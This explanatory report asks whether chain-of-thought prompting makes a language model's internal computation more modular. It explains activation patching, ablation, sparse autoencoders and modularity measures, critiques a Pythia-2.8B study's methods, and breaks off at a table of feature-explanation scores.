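# Does chain-of-thought prompting make a language model's internal computation more modular, and how could that be tested?

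## What are chain-of-thought prompting, activation patching and sparse autoencoders?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, whereas direct prompting gets it to answer immediately. Activation patching and sparse autoencoders are tools from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute internally. Activation patching tests which internal states affect an answer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those states in units that people may be able to interpret.

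### The prompt and the written steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt begins with a solved example about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In the direct version, the example gives only the answer, 11, and the model wrongly answers 27 to the apple problem. In the chain-of-thought version, the example also includes the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). The same model, without any retraining, then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

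Chain-of-thought prompting can also work without worked examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and one OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The gain depends on the task and the model. Among the models of 2022, Wei and colleagues saw it only at around 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights), and saw little or none on one-step problems. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a comparison across 20 benchmarks that found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic.

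CoT prompting changes what the model reads in two ways. The prompt alters the text that the model reads before it starts to reply. It also leads the model to write steps, and each step joins the text that the model reads for whatever comes next. Kojima and colleagues' procedure makes the two changes easier to distinguish because it prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the trigger sentence, and the model replies with the steps. The second contains all of that plus the steps and a phrase asking for the final answer. A researcher who records the network's state at the end of the first prompt sees the effect of the altered prompt alone, since no steps exist yet. Just before the final answer, both the altered prompt and the written steps affect the state, so a finding at one of these points may not hold at the other.

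Wei and colleagues ran two tests that help show which change matters for accuracy. In one, the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, so the model read worked reasoning but had to answer before writing any of its own. In the other, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation would have been, which gave it extra tokens with no content. Both versions scored about the same as direct prompting on GSM8K, which suggests that the content of steps written before the answer is what matters. But *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Lampinen and colleagues in which an explanation placed after the answer did help. A prompt might also change the internal computation a good deal without changing the score.

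### Inside the network

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Since layers only ever add, the stream after block $\ell$ is a plain sum:

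$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_k a_{j,k} + m_j\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{j,k}$ is the output of attention head $k$ in block $j$, and $m_j$ is the output of that block's MLP layer.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns weights to the current token and each earlier one, uses them to mix information from those tokens' residual streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the apple problem, a head at the end of the question might fetch the 6 from earlier in the text. The MLP layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. After the last block, another matrix converts the final token's stream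 into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again. With direct prompting, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition in the apple problem within a fixed number of layers before it answers. With CoT prompting, it can write the 3 and use it as input to later passes. Pan and colleagues call the first implicit reasoning and the second explicit reasoning.

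The weights are the same in every pass and under every prompt, but the activations, which are the values that streams, heads and neurons take, vary with the text. "Component" is a loose word for any part that a researcher can measure or alter separately, and even a small model has a great many. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) worked with Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 10,240 neurons in every MLP layer, and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers per token.

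### Patching and ablation

Recording a network's activations shows what happens as it processes a text, but finding out which activations the answer depends on requires changing them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the usual procedure with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in" (with the answer Paris), and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in" (with the answer Rome).

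1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards Paris.

A common measure is the logit difference, the score for Paris minus the score for Rome. The recovery ratio then puts the effect on a fixed scale:

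$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch. The ratio is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying that one activation restored half of the drop in the logit difference. A ratio of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The ratio usually falls between 0 and 1 but can fall outside that range.

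The measure can mislead because a corrupted run tends to put a high probability on the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model can lower the score for Rome, which raises the ratio even if the score for Paris doesn't rise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking each answer's score as well as the gap between them.

They also stress that patching only traces what differs between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts ask for a place, so patching will not reveal a component that represents "a place name comes next", even if the model relies on it heavily. The prompts for a CoT run and a direct run can differ in length, wording and whether they contain worked examples, so an activation copied between the runs may carry any of those differences along with whatever helps to solve the problem.

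A high recovery ratio means that the copied activation is enough to shift the output in that corrupted context, but it doesn't show that the component is necessary. Ablation tests necessity by running the clean prompt with the component's output replaced by an uninformative value and measuring how much worse the model does.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many prompts. Suppose a head's output along some direction averages 10 across prompts and is 12 on this one. Zero ablation removes all 12, which gives later layers a value far from any they received in training, so a bad result may reflect general disruption more than the loss of the head's contribution to the task. Mean ablation removes only the 2 that is particular to this prompt. Dutta and colleagues first tried zero ablation on Meta's Llama-2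 7B, found that it interfered destructively with the computation, and switched to mean ablation.

The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right input, as in an AND gate. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but ablating A in the clean run breaks it. If C needs the right input from only one of them, as in an OR gate, copying A restores the behaviour, and ablating A does no harm because B still supplies the right input. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A later head may depend on an earlier one, and redundant heads may compensate for each other.

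Patching can also run in the other direction, with corrupted activations copied into a clean run. Like ablation, this tests which components are necessary for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it to ablation because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal range. Below, "patching" on its own means copying clean activations into a corrupted run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says researchers should use both patching and ablation before claiming to have found the components behind a behaviour.

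### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching doesn't specify which parts of the model to patch. Neurons are hard to interpret, even though they seem like the natural choice. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron matters for an answer explains very little about how the model reached it.

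*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains neurons of this kind by superposition, in which a network can represent more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The paper describes tiny networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Larger spaces can hold many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions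 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If networks store features in this way, one neuron takes part in many features and one feature spreads over many neurons. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because there is no reason for any one of them to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 paper that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behavior.

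A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small separate network, trained on activations from the language model, with an encoder and a decoder. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of coefficients $c$, and the decoder turns $c$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

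$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training fits the matrix $M$ and the vector $b$. The rows of $M$ are the directions $f_i$, which make up the dictionary. Researchers also call these directions features, hoping that they match the features the network packed. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than the space has dimensions. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

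Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the coefficients (the sum of their absolute values) times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction, so the sparsity of the coefficients depends partly on the researcher's choice. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every $f_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

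A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Let the dictionary hold $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0, 1)$ and $f_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $x = (3, 4)$. One can rebuild $x$ perfectly as $3f_1 + 4f_2$, with an L1 norm of 7, or as $5f_3$, with an L1 norm of 5. The loss is lower for the second, which uses only one feature. An encoder with $b = (-4, -4, 0)$ produces it, since $Mx = (3, 4, 5)$ and the coefficients become $(0, 0, 5)$.

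The classic L1 penalty limits the number of active coefficients, but as a side effect it also holds down their size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes two newer designs that avoid this. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest coefficients and need no penalty, while JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active features directly. The L1 version is enough for following the work on CoT, since Chen and colleagues used it.

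Patching a feature combines the two tools. Keep the toy SAE, let $(3, 4)$ be the activation in a CoT run, and let $(2, 1)$ be the activation at the matching place in a direct run. For the direct run the encoder gives $(0, 0, 2)$, so feature 3 has strength 2 there against 5 in the CoT run. Cunningham and colleagues add only the difference, along the direction of the feature:

$$x' = (2, 1) + (5 - 2)\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)$$

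The model then runs its remaining layers on $x'$, and the experimenter measures the answer as before. Chen and colleagues instead swap the coefficient and then decode the whole list of coefficients, which in this example gives $5f_3 = (3, 4)$. The two patched vectors differ by $(0.8, -0.6)$, the part of the direct-run vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Decoding the whole list discards that part, so it would change the vector even without a swap. Both methods also assume that "feature 3" is the same direction in both runs, which needs checking unless one SAE encodes both.

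### The question

Chen and colleagues report that CoT prompting makes the internal computation of Pythia-2.8B "more modular". This report asks whether it does so in that model or any other. The comparison uses one model with fixed weights and one set of problems, each posed with and without CoT prompting. Under CoT prompting, the computation that leads to the answer may fall into more distinct parts, which a researcher could find, alter or remove while the rest went on working. Or the same spread-out computation may simply run on different text. To find out which, a researcher has to define a distinct part and determine whether any difference comes from the prompt or from the steps the model then writes.

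## What would make a computation modular rather than spread out?

CoT prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the connections between the model's parts stay the same. It changes the activations, which affect how much each connection contributes. A connection between two neurons multiplies the first neuron's value by a fixed weight, so it contributes nothing when that value is zero. The weights that an attention head assigns to tokens are activations, not fixed weights, so they also change with the text. If CoT prompting makes the computation more modular, it must therefore change which components are active or which of the available paths the answer depends on.

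Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural modularity, where the wiring falls into densely connected groups with few links between them, from functional modularity, where groups do distinct jobs. A prompt doesn't change the wiring, so it can affect only functional modularity, and researchers have no agreed measure of that. Béna and Goodman start from a list of properties that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor: a module carries out one sub-function of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, can fail without affecting the other modules, and has limited access to information outside itself.

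The structural measures are the most precise available, and researchers have adapted them to measure function by changing what the connections in the graph represent.

### Groups in the wiring

To measure structure, one draws the network as a graph with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. The most widely used score is Q, which Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, treats as a measure of how good a given division of a network is. For each group, it takes the share of all edges that fall inside the group and subtracts the share expected in a random network whose nodes have the same numbers of edges:

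$$Q = \sum_{a}\left[\frac{L_a}{m} - \left(\frac{d_a}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the network, $L_a$ is the number of those edges inside group $a$, and $d_a$ is the number of edges at each node, summed over the nodes in the group.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use the normalised cut instead, which is low when the groups are well separated:

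$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total edge weight at all the nodes in the group. An edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight for that connection.

Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with 7 edges. Each triangle has 3 internal edges and a degree total of 7. Splitting the graph into the two triangles gives a modularity of Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36, while putting all six nodes in one group gives 0. The normalised cut of the split is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Dividing that by the number of groups gives 1/7, which is the chance that a randomly chosen edge end in a group belongs to an edge that leaves the group.

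Filan and colleagues applied the normalised cut to image classifiers. Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some extent, so they compared each trained network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. In one test they trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) and then pruning away most of the weights. With ten groups, the trained networks had an average score of 6.69, against 7.42 for the shuffled copies, where a lower score means more clustering. Every trained network scored lower than all 320 of its shuffled copies. The statistical result is strong, but the groups were still heavily connected. Dividing the scores by ten shows that about 67% of the connection weight at a typical group crossed the group's boundary, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. "Clusterable" here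 means more divided than chance would make it, and these networks were much less clearly divided than two triangles joined by a bridge.

The results also vary between networks. Large models trained on the ImageNet photo collection clustered better than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but mid-sized networks trained on a smaller photo set, CIFAR-10, mostly did no better than their shuffles unless training combined dropout with pruning. The task also seems to matter. Filan and colleagues gave networks two pictures side by side. The networks clustered better relative to their shuffles when they had to add the pictures' classes, which suits processing each half separately, than when both pictures showed the same class.

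Q and the normalised cut can't be used to compare prompts, because they are calculated from a graph that contains only the model's weights. Pythia-2.8B has the same scores whether the prompt is an apple problem with worked steps, the same problem without them, or a recipe. Any difference could come only from the clustering algorithm, which starts from random guesses. It also isn't obvious what graph to draw for a transformer, because the residual stream links every component to every later one.

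### Graphs that a prompt can change

The remedy is to build the edges from what happens when the network runs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, did this for small image classifiers. They scored how similar each pair of neurons in a layer was and then looked for the division with the highest Q. One of their scores is the covariance of the two neurons' activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ over $K$ inputs:

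$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar{h}_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar{h}_j\big)\right|$$

Another uses the network's loss $L$, the quantity that training reduces:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

The second derivative measures how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's value. It is zero if the two neurons' contributions just add together. Lange and colleagues take the idea from Lipson, who argued in 2007 that a function is local to one part of a system to the extent that the part's effect doesn't depend on what lies outside it.

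With either score, a researcher could run the same 500 problems under both prompts and get a matrix and a value of Q for each prompt. A difference between the two values would be hard to interpret. For example, if problems with a large first number usually have a large second one, neurons that respond to the first number will covary with neurons that respond to the second. The covariance graph will then group them together even if they have separate functions. The loss-based graph is less affected by this correlation because it reflects what the neurons do to the output.

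Lange and colleagues call scores based on neurons' responses to inputs upstream and scores based on their effects on outputs downstream. Scores of the same kind produced much the same groups of neurons, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream groups. CoT prompting might therefore raise modularity as measured by how neurons respond to inputs but not as measured by how they affect the answer.

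The number of modules is also partly the researcher's choice. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, into 10, 15 or 20 modules. One large module covers programming when there are 10, but it splits into several when there are 20, including one for analysing and debugging code. Neither number is wrong, but comparing the number of modules under each prompt would mean little unless the researcher set that number by the same method for both.

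### What happens when parts are missing

A graph shows which neurons are similar by some measure, but finding out whether they do a job requires interfering with them. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups found by clustering neurons in image classifiers were important and coherent. A group is important if removing it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same thing. The researchers measured coherence in several ways, including whether removing a group lowered accuracy more for some image classes than others. They compared each group with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

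More of the clusters were highly important than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was often little or no more important than a random set of neurons. On their measure of average effect, where 1 means no different from a random set, clusters scored between 1.06 and 1.21 for importance in a network trained on ImageNet, and between 0.68 and 0.96 in one trained on CIFAR-10. The clusters showed almost no sign of specialising by class. In every network they tested this way, the gap between the most and least affected class was smaller on average for clusters than for random neurons. Yet a single artificial image could often activate a whole cluster unusually strongly, which suggests that its neurons shared some visual feature that cuts across classes. The same group can show both results, so whether it looks specialised depends on which subtasks the researcher tests.

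Groups built from activation correlations did about as well as groups built from weights. This mildly supports the weight-based method, but the result comes from image classifiers, which have no prompt to vary.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) start with a subtask and look for the part of the network that performs it. They object to using neurons as the unit of analysis because two computations can pass through the same neuron while relying on different weights.

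1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a score that sets the probability of keeping it, beginning at 0.9.
3. Train only the scores, on examples of one subtask, with a penalty that pushes down the score of any weight the subtask can do without.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5 and delete the rest.

The weights left after masking are enough for the network to perform the subtask. Inverting the mask deletes exactly those weights, which tests whether the network can still perform other subtasks without them.

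Csordás and colleagues tried this on a network that had to add or multiply two-digit numbers, modulo 100, depending on a signal in the input. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the network showed some tendency to use different weights for different functions. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which complicates any measure of overlap. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used the same 100 plus 280 more, the shared weights would be only 26% of all the weights in use, but 100% of addition's. The researchers therefore report both kinds of ratio.

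In another experiment, a network performed addition twice, computing a + b and c + d from separate inputs. With the first sum's mask, a feedforward network kept 100% accuracy on the first sum but fell to 1% on the second. With the mask inverted, accuracy was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. So the network had learned addition in two nearly independent places instead of using a single adder for both sums. This duplication is wasteful as a design, but it is highly modular in the sense that one part can be damaged and the other spared. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to specialise but don't tend to reuse, and that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on what the operation is.

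This matters for arithmetic word problems, where one step may repeat an earlier step's operation on different numbers. A researcher who found separate components for step one and step two could not infer that the model has a component for addition. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that some weights served particular cases, even though the same rules applied to all cases, in a transformer trained on the Mathematics Dataset and in networks that translated simple commands into actions.

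In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) point out a weakness of learned masks. Training a mask is a form of learning, and a good enough mask can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman checked that masks did substantially better on their trained networks. Anyone who trained one mask on a language model's CoT runs and another on its direct runs would need the same check, and would also have to ask how much of each subnetwork was created by training the mask rather than already present in the model.

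### How much structure does function need?

Béna and Goodman's own experiments connect the two kinds of modularity. They built a network from two groups of neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. Every neuron connected to every other within its group, and the experimenters controlled the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the groups. For this design Q has a simple form:

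$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

It runs from 0, when the groups are fully connected to each other, to 0.5, when they are cut off.

Each paper measured functional specialisation in three ways. In the 2021 version, with 100 neurons per group, two of the measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which corresponds to fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the groups in each direction. The third, based on weight masks, began to rise earlier but did not increase substantially until Q was around 0.4. Even at Q = 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5, the groups could show little or no specialisation. The 2025 paper used 25 neurons per group and again found only weak specialisation above 0.4, with a sharp rise near the maximum.

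Wiring that looks modular is therefore poor evidence of modular function, at least in a toy network. The two groups also specialised more when each had too few neurons to recognise both digits easily, and less when the two digits tended to match. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* studied recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step. It found that units stayed mixed on a task with two independent memory channels unless training added an explicit pressure to separate them. With that pressure, functional specialisation appeared before structural specialisation.

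In the result most relevant to prompting, Béna and Goodman (2025) kept the trained network's weights fixed and made the two digits appear at different times. While only one digit was visible, both groups came to carry information about it. When the other appeared, each group specialised in its own digit, but this specialisation faded as the groups continued to exchange information. Functional modularity can therefore depend on the input and on when it is measured, even if the weights don't change, so the idea that a prompt might change it is at least coherent. However, the main measure here was a separate small network trained to read each digit from a group's state, which detects information whether or not the original network uses it.

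There is now evidence of functional modularity in language models too. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, analysed circuits for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks recruited overlapping neurons in the models if they draw on the same brain network in humans, and distinct neurons if they draw on different networks. This division is much coarser than the one that matters for CoT prompting. The subtraction and the addition in the apple problem both look like formal reasoning, and a model could separate formal reasoning from social reasoning without separating those two steps.

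### Localisation, specialisation and separability

Three criteria cover what most of these studies are after, and a claim that a computation is modular should meet all of them.

Localisation is the degree to which a few components account for most of the causal effect on a task. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 attention heads. If ablating each head in turn showed that ten of them accounted for 80% of the total effect on subtraction, subtraction would be well localised among the heads. If the effect were spread evenly, ten heads would account for about 1%.

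Specialisation is the degree to which a set of components matters for one subtask and not for others. Localisation doesn't imply it, since the same ten heads might be just as vital for addition and for finding the numbers in the text. A simple index compares the drops in accuracy after removing the set:

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{own}} - d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{own}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

$d_{\text{own}}$ is the drop on the subtask that the set supposedly performs, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the average drop on the other subtasks. If removing the set lowers the score by 60 points on its own subtask and 5 on the others, the index is 55/65 = 0.85. If the drops are 35 and 30, the index is 5/65 = 0.08, although the two drops add up to 65 in both cases. In the double-addition network, deleting the weights for the first sum lowered the score by 80 points on that sum and 6 on the other, so the index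 is 74/86 = 0.86.

Béna and Goodman used a ratio of the same form in 2021 and noted its main limitation, that equal scores give 0 whether both are high or both are low. The ratio also ignores the size of the effect, so drops of 0.6 and 0.05 points give the same 0.85 as drops of 60 and 5. In 2025 they used the difference between rescaled scores, which would be small for the smaller drops. The simplest safeguard is to report the two drops next to the index. The researcher should also name the set's "own" subtask in advance, or choose it on separate problems, because picking whichever subtask loses the most accuracy guarantees a favourable value. If removing the set improves accuracy on other subtasks, $d_{\text{other}}$ is negative and the index can exceed 1.

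The index can also mislead when the model is better at some subtasks than others. Suppose it gets 90% on subtraction and 20% on addition, and removing some set of heads halves both. The drops are 45 and 10 points, so the index is 0.64, even though both subtasks lose the same proportion of their accuracy. Dividing each drop by the original accuracy brings the index to 0. If guessing would get some answers right, one should first subtract the chance level. Kojima and colleagues found that CoT prompting can raise accuracy several-fold. The increase may not be proportional across subtasks, so an index based on raw drops could rise or fall between prompts even if the model divides the work in the same way.

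Separability is the degree to which one part can be altered or replaced without disturbing what the others do. Testing it requires a different method when one subtask depends on another. In the apple problem, the model subtracts 20 from 23 and then adds 6 to the result. Removing the components that subtract will make the final answer wrong, but the components that add may still be working correctly on a wrong number. One could check by replacing the model's internal representation of 3 with that of 5. If the parts are separable, the answer should change from 9 to 11. If the answer becomes noise, the addition depended on something in the subtraction beyond its result. Researchers also use such replacements to test circuits.

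In the same example, if the researcher scores addition by the final answer, damage to subtraction counts as damage to both, and the specialisation index comes out near 0 even when separate parts of the model handle the two subtasks. Each subtask therefore needs its own score, measured with correct inputs from the steps before it.

### Why sparse does not mean modular

Sparsity, the share of units that are inactive on an input, is much easier to measure than any of this, but it doesn't show whether different units handle different steps. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons handles both steps of the apple problem. If only two neurons are active and both are essential to both steps, the layer is 98% sparse. Removing either neuron lowers the score by, say, 40 points on both subtraction and addition, so the index is 0. If instead all 100 neurons are active, with 50 used only for subtraction and 50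 only for addition, sparsity is 0% and the index is 1. The sparse version is more localised, which is one of the three criteria, but it has no separate parts for the two steps.

Interpretability is also different from modularity. A neuron that fires exactly when the text contains the number 6 is easy to interpret, but every step of the calculation might use it. Conversely, a block of 50 neurons that did all of the subtraction and nothing else would be a module, even if each neuron responded to a jumble of digits that made no sense on its own.

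The number of active features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an even weaker measure of modularity, because it also depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$. Using one fixed SAE for both prompts avoids that problem, but a difference in the number of active features still wouldn't show which steps those features are used in.

Sparsity can also make a computation look modular when it isn't. Suppose a researcher counts how many neurons two subtasks share in a Pythia-2.8B MLP layer, which has 10,240 neurons. If each subtask activated 1,000 neurons chosen at random, the two sets would share about 98, or nearly 10% of each set. If each activated only 100, they would share about one, or 1%. The subtasks would look far better separated in the second case, even though the neurons were chosen at random in both. Any comparison of overlap between prompts therefore has to subtract the overlap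 expected by chance at each level of sparsity, much as Filan and colleagues compared their networks with shuffled copies and Hod and colleagues compared their clusters with random sets.

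## What did the study that reported more modular computation measure?

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the steps that a model writes reflect the computation behind its answer. They inferred modularity from other results, without defining it or measuring it directly. In the abstract, they write that CoT prompting led to sparser activations and more interpretable features in the larger of their two models, "signalling more modular internal computation". In the methods section, they add that researchers often take sparse activations as a sign of modularity. A computation can be sparse and interpretable without being modular, so those two results alone don't show that CoT prompting made the computation more modular. The study also includes a patching experiment, which might support that claim in another way.

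Chen and colleagues presented the paper at the AI conference AAAI in Singapore in January 2026. Chen's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), which Plaat and van Stein supervised, describes the same experiments in more detail. The paper and the thesis leave several details of the procedure open, and some of them could change what the results mean. The team has put its code online, where these details could be checked.

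### Two prompts, read before the first step

The two models were Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-70M. The smaller one has 70 million parameters, 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per token. EleutherAI trained both on the same collection of text. The problems came from the training portion of GSM8K. For the CoT condition, Chen and colleagues put the same three examples, with detailed solutions, before each problem. For the direct condition, they gave the model only the problem.

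The CoT prompt doesn't only add reasoning. It is also several times longer and contains examples, while the direct prompt has none. In 2022, Wei and colleagues matched the examples by giving their direct prompt the same ones with the working removed. Without such a prompt, any difference between the conditions could come from the worked steps, from seeing three solved problems of any sort, or from the extra text.

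The team recorded each model's activations at the final token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The study therefore measures how the altered prompt affects the model, but not how the written steps do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a closely related limitation, that patching only the final token can't trace effects through the reasoning process. By contrast, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied activations from the tokens of the written reasoning into a direct run.

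The team recorded and patched activations in the residual stream at layer 2. They chose an early layer because Cunningham and colleagues had found SAE features easier to interpret there. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to get readable features, but Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, so by layer 2 it has done less than a tenth of its processing and is unlikely to have worked through much of a multi-step problem. Chen notes in the thesis that a study of one layer can't show how CoT prompting affects the others. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) instead patched layer by layer.

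It's also unclear which token's residual stream the team measured. The CoT prompt has "Q:" before the current problem and "A:" after it, so its final token is probably a colon. Chen and colleagues describe the direct prompt as only the current problem. If that means it has no "A:", its final token is usually a question mark. The residual stream starts as the token's own vector, and by layer 2 only a few components have added to it. In that case, much of the measured difference between the prompts could be the difference between two punctuation marks. The team put both kinds of prompt through the same formatting pipeline, so both may end in "A:", but neither the paper nor the thesis confirms this.

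The maximum input length, which the paper gives as 256 tokens, raises a similar problem. The tennis-ball example from Wei and colleagues is short, and it takes up roughly 65 tokens with its working. Three examples of that length would use about 195 tokens and leave about 60 for the current problem, which isn't enough for some GSM8K problems. If the software cut the excess from the end, as is usual, the CoT reading would come from partway through the problem, before the model had processed the question. If the three examples alone filled the 256 tokens, every CoT prompt would be the same text and give the same reading. Chen and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they avoided truncation, subject only to this maximum. It is unclear how many prompts reached it.

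### Were the features easier to interpret?

The team trained a separate SAE for each model and each prompt at two sizes, with dictionary ratios of 4 and 8. For Pythia-2.8B, those ratios would normally mean 10,240 and 20,480 features. The team then tested how well a short description of a feature could predict when it is active.

Chen explains the scoring in the thesis. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo read passages on which a feature was strongly active, and some on which it was weakly active, and described what the strong ones had in common. Using only that description, a language model then predicted how active the feature would be at each token of other text. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means the description predicts the feature perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help.

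| Model | CoT features, mean (SD) | Direct features, mean (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.056 (0.147) | −0.013 (0.071) | 0.004 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.018 (0.125) | 0.016 (0.116) | 0.935 |

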